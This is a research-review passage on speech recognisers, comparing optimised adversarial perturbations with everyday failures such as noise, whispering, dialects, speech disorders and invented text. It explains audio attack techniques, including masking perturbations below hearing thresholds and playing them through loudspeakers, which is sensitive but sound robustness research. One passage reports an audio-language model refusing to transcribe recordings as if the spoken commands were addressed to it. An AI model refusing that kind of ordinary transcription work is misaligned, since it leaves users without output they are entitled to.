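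Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec models resist attacks best, but that conclusion depends on which recordings they attacked. For most models, their average combines LibriSpeech with TEDLIUM, a collection of TED talks. On LibriSpeech alone, Whisper large-v2 did marginally better under PGD, losing 43.6 points compared with 44.3 for the large wav2vec 2.0. On TEDLIUM, Whisper lost 63.6 points and wav2vec 2.0 lost 17.9.

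The paper notes this difference between the collections but doesn't explain it. The search for perturbations may have stalled on the TED talks when the target was a wav2vec model. Gaussian noise harmed the large wav2vec 2.0 model about as much on TEDLIUM (24.7 points) as on LibriSpeech (28.2), so the talks weren't generally easier for it. Canary's PGD score comes from LibriSpeech only, so its place in the combined ranking is also unreliable.

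A fairer comparison uses one collection and one kind of noise. The detailed results cover both Gaussian noise and PGD on LibriSpeech for 15 recognisers, and the rank correlation between the two is about 0.15. Canary ranks first in noise but tenth under PGD, while the large wav2vec 2.0 ranks thirteenth in noise and second under PGD. A recogniser's performance in noise barely helps predict its performance under PGD, except in comparisons within a family such as Whisper.

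The benchmark also includes a comparison that approximates an experiment on training data. Three wav2vec 2.0 models have the same size, 317 million parameters, but learned from different amounts of speech. The self-trained one also learned from transcripts that a model generated for unlabelled recordings. The table gives the rise in WER in percentage points.

| wav2vec 2.0 large | Hours of speech | Gaussian noise, LibriSpeech | PGD, LibriSpeech | Gaussian noise, TEDLIUM | PGD, TEDLIUM |
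|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 960 | 28.2 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 17.9 |
| "Robust" | 63,000 | 15.1 | 61.0 | 15.7 | 17.9 |
| Self-trained | 60,000 | 17.1 | 58.0 | 19.3 | 24.0 |

The "robust" model roughly halves the harm from noise on LibriSpeech but increases the harm from attacks by 17 points. On TEDLIUM it again does better in noise but no better under attack. The self-trained model follows the same pattern on LibriSpeech and is somewhat worse under attack on TEDLIUM. These models were not trained as a controlled experiment, and PGD may have worked better against the newer ones. Still, the results are hard to explain if each model has a single tolerance for added sound that training raises or lowers.

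Resistance also varies with the type of attack. A recogniser can be easy to attack one recording at a time and still resist a perturbation computed on other recordings. In the English comparison, Whisper base degrades the most of the nine models under PGD, at 88.5 points, and the least under universal perturbations, at 2.7.

### Training on attacks to withstand noise

If attacks and noise cause errors through the same weakness, training a recogniser on attacks should also help it recognise speech in ordinary noise.

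In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), Sun, Yeh and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training of a convolutional network that already trained on noisy speech. After each update on a small batch of recordings, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moved every input value by ε in the direction that raised the loss, and trained on the result with the correct labels. The inputs were energies in 40 frequency bands rather than audio samples, so their ε of 0.3 isn't comparable with a limit on changes to a waveform.

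The researchers tested the recogniser on Aurora-4, a collection of newspaper sentences read aloud, with added noise and recordings from different microphones. Some versions also had teacher–student training, in which a network given the clean recording guides one given the noisy copy. The table gives the word error rates.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Different microphone | Noise and different microphone | Average |
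|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| Standard, with attacks | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher–student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher–student, with random changes | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |
| Teacher–student, with attacks | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |

On Aurora-4, training on attacks lowered the average word error rate (WER) from 11.05% to 9.49%. Most of the gain came from recordings that combined noise with a different microphone. For noise alone, WER fell by only 0.24 points, or 0.07 with teacher–student training, so the results are better evidence that training on attacks helps with unfamiliar microphones than that it helps with noise. On CHiME-4, where people spoke into a tablet on buses, in cafés and on streets, it lowered the WER on real recordings from 30.55% to 28.82%.

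The random changes are a good control because they move each input value by +ε or −ε, as the attack does, so the peak and the energy both match. Random changes lowered the average by 0.22 points compared with teacher–student training alone, while attacks of the same size lowered it by 1.20. The direction of the changes therefore matters in training as well as in testing. However, Sun and colleagues tested only ordinary speech conditions, so their results don't show whether the recogniser also became harder to attack.

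A derivation in *TransferBreaker* helps explain when training on attacks could help in noise. For small perturbations, standard adversarial training approximately minimises

L(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖_q,

where L is the loss, ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the audio, and q = 1 under a peak limit, which makes the norm the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Lowering this sum tends to make the model less sensitive in every direction, including those of random noise. But faint noise does little harm to begin with, and noise loud enough to matter is too large for the approximation.

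The paper's own defence, which trains on perturbations computed for a public model, is narrower. It replaces the second term with

ε · ⟨∇ₓL_t(x, y), u_b(x)⟩.

Here L_t is the new model's loss, u_b(x) is the most harmful direction for the public model, and the brackets denote the inner product. This term penalises the new model's response in one direction per recording. A model could reduce this penalty almost to zero and remain just as sensitive to noise, because noise is spread over tens of thousands of directions.

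The defended recogniser could also remain sensitive to other attacks. Perturbations still transferred to it when the attacker computed them on a substitute model trained with the same defence. The researchers then added perturbations that combine the gradients of the public and new models, which improved resistance to these attacks but reduced protection against the original ones.

Olivier and Raj suggest that adversarial training could help speech recognisers generalise to new conditions, but published tests of current adversarially trained recognisers in ordinary noise are hard to find. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* instead tests such recognisers with a different kind of attack, using voice conversion to change how a sentence sounds while keeping its words. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training did not help a digit classifier in noise, which is a reason not to assume that it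 helps current recognisers.

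## Physical size and what listeners hear

A perturbation with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 dB has about 3% of the speech's amplitude, but we can't tell from that whether anyone can hear it. In *13dB Miracle*, a post to a mailing list on hearing, Slaney (2025) shares several versions of a musical example made by J. J. Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg. Each version has an SNR of 13 dB, so the noise has about 22% of the music's amplitude, but the versions sound very different depending on where the noise lies in frequency and time.

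A "large" perturbation may therefore be one that changes the recogniser's input a lot or one that people notice easily. The two often differ.

### Auditory masking

A perturbation's physical size differs from what listeners hear mainly because of masking, in which one sound makes another harder to hear. For example, a loud tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a quieter one at 990 Hz that would be audible in a silent room. *Dompteur* (2021) explains that people have a hearing threshold at each frequency, and a louder sound raises the threshold at nearby frequencies. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) treats anything below the raised threshold as effectively imperceptible.

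Masking also extends over time. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) models it as starting up to 20 milliseconds before a loud sound and lasting up to 100 milliseconds after it. A vowel can mask a perturbation that occurs during or just after it, while steady hiss with the same total energy is audible in a longer pause. Background noise adds more masking. According to HyperPhysics' *Masking*, if white noise gets 10 dB louder, other sounds must also be about 10 dB louder to be heard.

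*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used hearing thresholds, as MP3 encoders do, to decide where to put a perturbation. In its listening tests, masking greatly improved the sound quality, and people transcribed only the original speech. But Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, point out that listeners still rated the attacked audio considerably lower than the clean audio, so a perturbation may be audible even when a masking model predicts it will be hidden.

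### What PESQ and STOI predict

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality, 2001) was designed for telephone networks and codecs. It aligns the clean and altered recordings, estimates how loud each would sound at every frequency and moment, and converts the differences into a predicted quality rating. STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility, 2011) predicts how well people will understand the words. It tracks how the level in each frequency band rises and falls over stretches of about 0.4 seconds, then averages the correlations between the clean and altered patterns.

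Faint hiss can lower PESQ while leaving STOI almost perfect, because it barely disturbs the pattern of loud syllables. In *TransferBreaker*, about four hours of attacked Polish speech at 27 dB scored 0.97 on STOI but only 3.0 on PESQ, which has a maximum of about 4.5. The paper attributes most of the PESQ loss to hiss between words. It calls the perturbations "unobtrusive", but neither score measures whether a listener would notice them.

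PESQ can still rank adversarial sounds well. In *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), 14 people rated 80 samples of clean speech, speech with random noise and six kinds of attacked speech. PESQ scores correlated with their ratings at 0.90 for individual samples and 0.96 for the averages of the eight groups. These correlations don't show that PESQ can find the point at which a perturbation becomes inaudible. The attacks also targeted UTMOS, a network that predicts quality ratings, rather than a speech recogniser.

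A score becomes much less reliable when an attacker optimises for it. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked speech denoisers, which clean up noisy speech. Lowering the output's STOI made it unintelligible, as intended. When they tried to make the output resemble a chosen sentence by raising its STOI for that sentence, the score sometimes exceeded 0.5, but a listener could make out at most a faint robotic trace of the words. Neural quality predictors and Whisper's error rate also worked poorly as objectives, because optimising for them produced audio that fooled the scoring network.

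*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) had 200 volunteers compare clean and attacked music and concluded that existing automatic measures should be replaced with one closer to human hearing. Because music differs from speech, this result provides little evidence about PESQ and STOI.

### Perturbations that were small only on average

Vadillo and Santana tested whether people notice perturbations that earlier papers would have considered acceptable. They attacked a network that classifies one-second clips as one of ten spoken commands, an unknown word or silence. For each class, they computed universal perturbations under the same energy limit. For every class except silence, the perturbations' peak was on average 40 to 48 dB below the recording's, well beyond the 32 dB they took as the usual standard.

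Eighteen people each listened to 12 clips, named the command and rated how natural the clip sounded from 1 to 5. They identified about 94% of the commands correctly, and only 4 of the 13 mistakes involved attacked clips. However, the attacked clips sounded less natural to them. They gave 33% of these clips a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 65.5% of the clean ones.

Each person then completed six ABX trials, in which they heard two versions of a recording, A and B, followed by X, and said which of the two X was. Guessing would be right half the time. The last column below shows an estimate of how far the perturbation's average amplitude was below the clip's, assuming that the perturbation used its whole energy limit and that the audio ran from −1 to 1.

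| Original clip | Correct ABX answers | Estimated level below the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% | Less than 24 dB |
| Medium | 91.7% | 24 to 44 dB |
| Loud | 55.6% | More than 44 dB |

Vadillo and Santana conclude that the usual measures don't reliably reflect perception. These estimates suggest, more narrowly, that the average over the whole collection concealed the variation between clips. Quiet clips had the lowest SNRs, so the SNR of each clip might have predicted detection fairly well.

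The timing of the perturbation is a more serious problem for SNR. Vadillo and Santana separated each clip into a vocal part, containing about 95% of the clip's energy, and the background around it. In the background, where there was little sound to mask the perturbation, its average level was less than 32 dB below the recording's in most clips, and less than 20 dB below in about half. SNR over the whole clip does not reflect this because almost all the energy in the calculation comes from the voice.

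The test had only six listeners and 36 trials at each loudness. The 95% confidence interval for loud clips runs from 38% to 72%, so some listeners may have heard a difference. The results also apply mainly to universal perturbations, which Vadillo and Santana chose because perturbations fitted to individual recordings had seemed imperceptible in their initial experiments.

### Speech that people supposedly can't understand

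Some attacks are far too obvious to pass as clean speech but are supposed to be impossible for people to understand. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied one that starts with a synthetic voice speaking a command and removes the features that CMU Sphinx, an older speech recogniser, doesn't use. Sphinx still recognises the command, while people hear a garbled noise. In an earlier study, nobody could transcribe these sounds.

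Lepori and Firestone suspected that transcription was too hard a test to show partial understanding. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and gave them two options per question, so guessing would produce 50% accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
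| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the last word after one hearing, without seeing the options first | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The reversed clips had the same length, loudness and frequencies as the originals, so people must have responded to some pattern of speech. Answering the sums required more than detecting such a pattern. Someone who heard only "minus" could guess that the smaller answer was more likely, but accuracy was 67.8% even on questions where that guess would be wrong.

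Lepori and Firestone interpret the sums as evidence of complete or nearly complete comprehension. That may be true of some trials, but if people either understood each one or guessed at random, an accuracy of 64.6% means they understood only about 29% of the sums. The phrases with missing words may also have been unusually clear, because they came from the 20 clips that people had classified most accurately in the second experiment.

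We can't tell from these results whether small perturbations are audible, because the clips are not ordinary recordings with a faint sound added. The results do show that a failed transcription is weak evidence that people understood nothing. The 2018 masking study relied on transcription to conclude that listeners couldn't comprehend the hidden text. A two-choice test might have found some understanding, although Lepori and Firestone accept that commands hidden in normal speech seem especially hard to decipher.

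### The same damage with a less audible perturbation

If masking matters, an attacker should be able to cause the same damage with a less noticeable perturbation. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this on denoisers, which output sound instead of text, so the results don't show how many words a recogniser would get wrong.

The researchers attacked one recording in several ways, adjusting the limits on the simpler attacks until each lowered STOI at least as much as their full method. Attacks that limited only the peak or total energy of the spectrum put sound at frequencies and moments where it was easy to hear. The full method kept the perturbation 12 dB below the estimated masking thresholds and accounted for masking over time. Without masking over time, the attack needed limits 3.6 dB higher to lower STOI by a comparable amount. The researchers judged audibility by listening themselves, but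 anyone can check their judgements against the published samples.

For a larger listening test, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the thresholds by 16 dB. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers compared 12 pairs of clean and attacked recordings and answered 59% of the ABX trials correctly. This was not significantly above the 50% expected by chance in a statistical test that allowed for differences between people and between recordings. The result would be significant if all 180 answers were treated as independent, so a few people may have heard a difference in some clips. Listeners could transcribe the attacked input reasonably well, but almost none of the denoisers' output from it.

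Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, found less benefit from masking. They tried to make denoisers output a different sentence, and scored the attacked input with POLQA, a successor to PESQ. Tightening the energy limit at a fixed masking setting raised one model's average SNR from 0.5 to 32.5 dB and its POLQA score from 1.84 to 4.59. POLQA varied much less when only the masking changed. For one model, it was 2.96 with loose masking, 3.14 with tighter masking and 2.58 with the tightest.

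The difference may come from how the two studies applied masking. Schwarzer and colleagues reduced any part of the perturbation that exceeded its masking threshold. Makarov and colleagues weakened or stopped further changes at a frequency as the perturbation there approached or passed the threshold, but this didn't reduce sound that was already above it.

Perturbation energy also remained important for controlling the output, as in targeted attacks on Whisper. At an SNR of 32.5 dB, the WER against the attacker's sentence was 117%, compared with 19% at 0.5 dB.

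### When the waveform changes but the speech sounds the same

Waveform norms can also greatly overstate how different two recordings sound. Delaying a steady 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds, half its period, reverses the sign of each sample. The difference between the new tone and the original has twice the original's amplitude, for an SNR of −6 dB, but the two tones sound alike. Schwarzer and colleagues note that delaying speech by a few milliseconds can likewise cause a very large squared error with almost no loss of intelligibility.

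This problem applies to the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. WavLM converts a recording into a series of feature vectors. The attacker changes these features by up to 10% of their total norm, and a vocoder generates new audio from the result. The new waveform can sound like the same sentence without matching the original sample by sample.

The paper measures changes in the features and the sound quality, but not the distance between the waveforms, so it doesn't show how much a norm would misstate the perturbation's size. It calls exact norm matching "not meaningful" across attacks of such different kinds and instead requires every attack to score at least 2.5 on three automatic quality measures. Clean speech scored between 3.07 and 3.76, so this is a loose match, and two attacks could both pass and still sound quite different.

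With the standard settings, the attacked speech scored 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59 on these measures, compared with 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76 for clean speech. Ten volunteers also compared clean and attacked clips and reported no difference in 86% of pairs. When they heard attacked clips on their own, they found no significant distortion in 92%. Their transcripts had a WER of 5.47%, compared with 75.43% for Whisper small.

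The reported 86% is weaker evidence of stealth than a score near 50% in an ABX test. People asked whether they notice a difference may say no when unsure, even if they could choose correctly between two options. The low human WER is much clearer evidence that the words remained intelligible.

When the researchers removed the part of the attack's objective that targets the recogniser, Whisper's WER was 6.6%, close to its clean rate of 4.75%. Generating a new waveform therefore did little harm by itself. However, the features may have changed less without that part of the objective, so the comparison doesn't control for the size of the change. A better control would be to add random changes of equal norm to the features and pass them through the same vocoder.

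### Choosing a measure

An experimenter who wants to measure how sensitive a recogniser is to added sound should match the attack and the noise by energy or peak amplitude, and preferably by spectrum too. Matching by PESQ is a poor substitute, because a recogniser may respond to sounds that people can't hear. For resynthesised speech, the experimenter should compare changes of equal size in the features.

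ABX is a strict test of stealth because the listener can compare the attacked recording with the clean one. A victim would usually hear only the attacked version, so the real risk is better estimated by having listeners rate the naturalness of single clips, with attacked and clean clips mixed together. SNR and PESQ can help select clips for these tests, especially if the experimenter also measures the perturbation's level in pauses.

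The most direct measure of intelligibility is how accurately people transcribe the speech. STOI can estimate intelligibility without a listening test, provided nobody has optimised the sound to raise its STOI score. To test a claim that people can't understand a hidden command, two-choice questions are better than transcription because they can detect partial understanding that a transcript would miss.

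## Failures without an optimiser

Most errors in everyday speech recognition are not caused by an attacker. They happen when someone talks across a noisy room, whispers, pauses for too long, or has an accent that was rare in the training data. The amount of added sound in these failures ranges from none to a lot.

### Noise, distance and other voices

*FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors increase with noise when the microphone is across the room. The researchers recorded 15 people in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the speech would sound in 14 furnished rooms with other sounds present. They calculated the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at the microphone, counting only the moments when the person was speaking. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for the 15 leading systems.

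| Condition | SNR | Mean WER | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close speech, no echo | No added noise | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% |
| Across a room | 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% |
| Across a room | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% |
| Across a room | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% |

The error rate roughly doubles with each step up in noise, so the amount of noise matters. Between the midpoints of the two noisiest bands, WER rises by about 2.6 points per decibel. Whisper's WER rose at a similar rate under Olivier and Raj's PGD attacks, but at SNRs of 35 to 40 dB.

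Part of the first increase probably comes from echo, which this SNR doesn't measure. Saini and colleagues count the reflections of the talker's voice as speech, so a very echoey room without noise would have a perfect SNR. Movement also added errors at similar SNRs, but only 1.3 to 2.7 points on average.

Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the room simulator, but they checked it against measurements from a real office. WER differed by an average of 1.7 points between the real and simulated acoustics. This result is reassuring, although it comes from only one site.

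*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested current commercial services on recordings from a real room. A loudspeaker played 100 audiobook sentences to a distant microphone in quiet, with babble, or with a television on. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Original WER | Distant microphone | With babble | With television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 38.7% | 10.3% |
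| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 2.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 12.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 62.5% | 17.7% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 85.1% | 29.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 94.9% | 50.4% |

The same television raised the WER by about 3 points for Zoom and 40 for Deepgram, so the effect of a sound depends on the system, even at a fixed level. Babble raised the WER more than the television did for every system, but we don't know how loud each was at the microphone, so we can't attribute the difference to the type of sound.

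Most of the systems failed in babble by leaving words out. Deepgram omitted 93.5% of the words and added almost none. In the noisiest band that Saini and colleagues tested, the two smallest Whisper models instead repeated phrases or made up sentences, which gave them word error rates of 117% and 137%.

*Oído* (2026) gives a clearer example of noise type mattering more than noise level. It tested small recognisers designed for a five-dollar microcontroller. At an SNR of 5 dB, where the noise has 56% of the speech's amplitude, car noise added less than 0.3 points to the WER and kitchen or living-room noise added 1 to 2. Cafeteria noise, which includes other people talking, added 4.7 to 6.0.

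Car noise is mostly a low rumble, so it covers little of the speech. An SNR of 5 dB also falls within the noisiest band in *FFASR*, where the average system got 41% of words wrong. The recognisers differ, but the contrast shows that SNR alone is a poor predictor of how many words a system will get wrong.

In natural conversations, people also talk over each other. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) links some high error rates to overlapping speech, where recognisers tend to transcribe only one speaker. It links other high error rates to stretches that the human transcribers had marked as unintelligible.

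### Text that nobody spoke

In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues sent 13,140 short interview segments to OpenAI's Whisper service (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 1.4% of the segments, often after transcribing the real words accurately. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful because the invented text described violence, made false claims about people or imitated an authority.

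One transcript ended by directing the reader to the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency, although nobody had mentioned it. An unexpected web address therefore does not by itself show that someone optimised the audio. It is strong evidence only if the attacker chose the address beforehand.

Koenecke and colleagues found possible cases of invented text by transcribing each segment twice and looking for differences. They missed any invented text that appeared identically both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

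Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. People with aphasia paused more, and Whisper was more likely to invent text in segments with a larger non-vocal share. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because the difference was small. Segments with invented text were 29% non-vocal on average, compared with 26% for the rest.

By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments that had caused Whisper to produce invented text still did so. Services from five other companies produced none on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was biased against Whisper because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed. It would have missed any invented text that the other services produced on the remaining segments.

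Later work found the problem in other recognisers. *HALAS* (2026) had people check several modern systems' transcripts of difficult audio, and they found invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of utterances, depending on the system. A small set of phrases accounted for most of the inventions.

Speech recognisers produce invented text much more often when the audio contains no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on silence and on real recordings without voices, while *Calm-Whisper* (2025) used short clips of city sounds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognisers on a collection of noise recordings.

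| Audio | Recogniser | Clips with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* |
| Real audio without voices | Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* |
| City sounds | Whisper large-v3 | 99.97% | *Calm-Whisper* |
| City sounds | A CTC model | 13.52% | *Calm-Whisper* |
| Noise | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
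| Noise | FunASR | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

These rates depend heavily on the test audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites another test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for only 40.3% of non-speech inputs. The noise collection in *Whisper-Aware LLM* also came from researchers promoting a competing method, which scored 4.5% on it.

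When a clip contains no speech, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) isn't useful because there is nothing to compare the noise with. Word error rate (WER) is undefined because its formula divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Researchers instead measure the share of these clips for which the recogniser outputs any text.

Failures on silence are the clearest evidence that perturbation size and optimisation don't explain every failure, because no sound has been added, optimised or not. Mansoor and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper-1 service wrote text for all ten of their clips without speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." A more plausible cause than any perturbation is that Whisper's decoder can fall back on phrases it learned in training when the audio contains almost no information. A CTC model can more easily output nothing, by labelling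 every frame as blank.

Retraining supports this explanation. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes a version of Whisper trained both to ignore non-speech audio and to transcribe the commonly invented phrases when someone actually says them. It produced text for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and for 47.8% of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%, but its WER on LibriSpeech rose by about half a point. Both versions were tested on the same audio, so the change in training must have removed these errors.

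Training a recogniser not to produce text for silence can also make it delete real speech. Another version tested in the paper produced text for only 16.7% of silent clips, but it deleted 58% of repeated speech.

### Clear recordings of unfamiliar speech

Whispering causes large errors in some systems even without background noise. Mansoor and colleagues used recordings of 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper in a soundproof studio. Gemini's WER rose from 0.9% on normal speech to 1.1% on whispered speech, while Zoom's rose from 0.9% to 25.0%. Zoom had the lowest error rate of all the systems in babble, so its tolerance of noise didn't protect it against whispering.

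Some of these errors occur before the audio reaches the recogniser. Many applications use a voice activity detector, a program that discards audio without speech. When Mansoor and colleagues put the detector Silero in front of Whisper, the WER on the whispered passages rose from 11.5% to 38.3% because Silero discarded much of the speech. But Silero also stopped Whisper from inventing text on their clips without speech.

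Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software, which gives them an interest in how these services compare. They released their code and every transcript, so others can check the results.

Speech disorders also raise error rates without any added sound. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. WER was 6 to 10 points higher for people with aphasia than for the control group. It averaged 30.5% for people with global aphasia, the most severe type in the study, and about 7% for the control group.

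In a regression that accounted for pauses and background noise, aphasia still added about 7 points, while noise had very little effect. That doesn't show that noise is harmless, because Mei and colleagues estimated background noise from the energy of the entire recording, which includes the person's voice.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found a similar pattern for dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the muscles used in speech. Error rates were low when the disorder was mild but exceeded 51% for every system when it was severe.

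A language model that accepts speech can also fail after understanding the words. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gave models clinical information about the speaker. With this information, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4%. It treated commands meant for a digital assistant as requests to itself and replied that it couldn't fulfil them.

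Dialect is another source of error. The 11 systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had WERs of 2.6% to 14.3% on Modern Standard Arabic, but 48.8% to 61.8% on Emirati Arabic. Some of the gap may come from spelling, since Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a correctly recognised word can count as an error. The recordings also came from different collections, with only 20 clips in each. Even so, every system did badly on Emirati Arabic, so switching from one to another wouldn't help much.

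### Distortions made without gradients

Many of the distortions that Shah and colleagues tested are easy to make in an audio editor. They filtered recordings, changed their pitch or speed, and added effects such as chorus and tremolo. They chose the settings in advance and used the same ones for every recogniser, so these distortions aren't optimised.

SNR is a poor measure of the size of a perturbation. Halving the volume of a recording x is the same as adding δ = −0.5x, which gives an SNR of 6 dB. Noise at that level would put the recording in the worst band of *FFASR*, but halving the volume barely affects the clarity of the speech.

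A distortion is optimised if someone chose it for its effect on a recogniser, even if they did not use gradients. Shah and colleagues note that attackers who can only submit inputs and see the results typically use gradient-free optimisation. Trying 50 pitch shifts and keeping the one the recogniser handles worst is also optimisation, whereas applying one preset pitch shift to every recording is not. This search is a weak form of optimisation because pitch has only one setting to adjust, while a perturbation has tens of thousands of samples.

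The same distinction applies to processing that garbles a command for people but leaves it recognisable to a machine. An attacker who adjusts the processing until the recogniser accepts the command is optimising, even with simple tools.

Some experiments fall between these cases. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) added other sounds before, after or on both sides of 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, producing 416,000 combinations. The paper calls sounds that trigger invented text accidental adversarial examples. Nobody designed the sounds to fool Whisper, but the researchers chose these arrangements because they had already seen them cause a lot of invented text. The results can show which sounds trigger invented text, but not how often people encounter those sounds.

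### Attacks in the real world

Outside research, documented attacks that use optimised perturbations against deployed speech recognisers are hard to find. CommanderSong's success against iFlytek's system shows that such attacks are possible.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happen. A victim would see a wrong transcript, which looks like any other mistake. If attackers affected one recording in every thousand on a service that already invented text in 14, few people would notice. The provider could investigate only if it had kept the audio.

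There may also be few attacks to report, because attackers have easier options. Someone who wants a voice assistant to obey a command can play a recording of it. An optimised perturbation is worth the effort mainly when people nearby mustn't understand the command.

Playing a perturbation through the air also makes the attack harder. In a digital attack, the recogniser receives x + δ exactly as computed. If the attacker plays δ from a loudspeaker while someone speaks, it receives

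h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ δ + n,

where h₁ and h₂ describe how the room changes each sound on its way to the microphone, ∗ means convolution (adding up the delayed echoes), and n is background noise.

When the perturbation comes from a separate loudspeaker, its alignment with the speech depends on the positions of both sound sources and the microphone. At 1,000 Hz, a sound wave is about 34 centimetres long, so moving the loudspeaker 17 centimetres further from the microphone reverses the perturbation's sign relative to the speech. In the linear model, this would turn a harmful change into a helpful one. Playing the speech and the perturbation through the same loudspeaker largely avoids this problem, because the room changes both in nearly the same way.

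An attacker can optimise the perturbation to work across many simulated rooms and positions, but it then can't fit any one of them perfectly, so it generally needs more energy.

Background noise may weaken the attack further. If a perturbation is 35 dB quieter than the speech and the room noise is 15 dB quieter than the speech, the noise is 20 dB louder than the perturbation. Olivier and Raj removed most of an attack's damage with noise about 26 dB louder than the perturbation. But an attacker could prepare for the noise or play the perturbation more loudly.

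Sound level also depends on distance, falling by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles in open air, although echoes reduce this loss indoors. If a person speaks half a metre from a phone and an attacker's loudspeaker is four metres away, then without echoes the perturbation loses 18 dB more than the speech on its way to the phone. For the perturbation to arrive 20 dB below the speech, the loudspeaker must be only 2 dB quieter than the person when each is measured from the same distance. A perturbation that is faint at the microphone may therefore be obvious to someone standing beside the loudspeaker.

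An attack played through the air needs a louder perturbation, and how many decibels louder depends on the room, the positions of the talker and loudspeaker, and how much the attacker knows about these beforehand.

### How common a cause is and how much harm it does

Ordinary noise and unfamiliar speech almost certainly cause more errors than optimised attacks do. They occur whenever people use recognisers in kitchens, cars and meetings, while an attack requires someone with a motive and some technical skill. This is consistent with the finding that an optimised perturbation does far more damage than white noise of the same size.

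The total damage from each cause is how often it occurs multiplied by how much harm it does each time. Suppose 10% of recordings contain enough noise to add 16 points to the WER, the difference between close speech and the 8 to 12 dB band in *FFASR*. Noise then adds 1.6 points to the average WER. The PGD attack that added 71.5 points to Whisper's WER would have to affect about 1 recording in 45 to add as much.

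WER can hide the most serious harm. A targeted attack that makes an assistant open a malicious website might change only a few words, and an invented diagnosis in a patient's notes might add only a few. Harm per decibel is meaningless for silence, dialects and speech disorders, because there is no added sound to measure.

The published error rates don't show how common each cause is, because researchers choose how many noisy, whispered or silent recordings to test. To measure that, a provider would need to take a random sample of recordings from ordinary use, with permission, and have people transcribe them and identify the likely cause of each error. The reviewers could still mistake a faint attack for an ordinary recognition error unless they also tested the audio for attacks.
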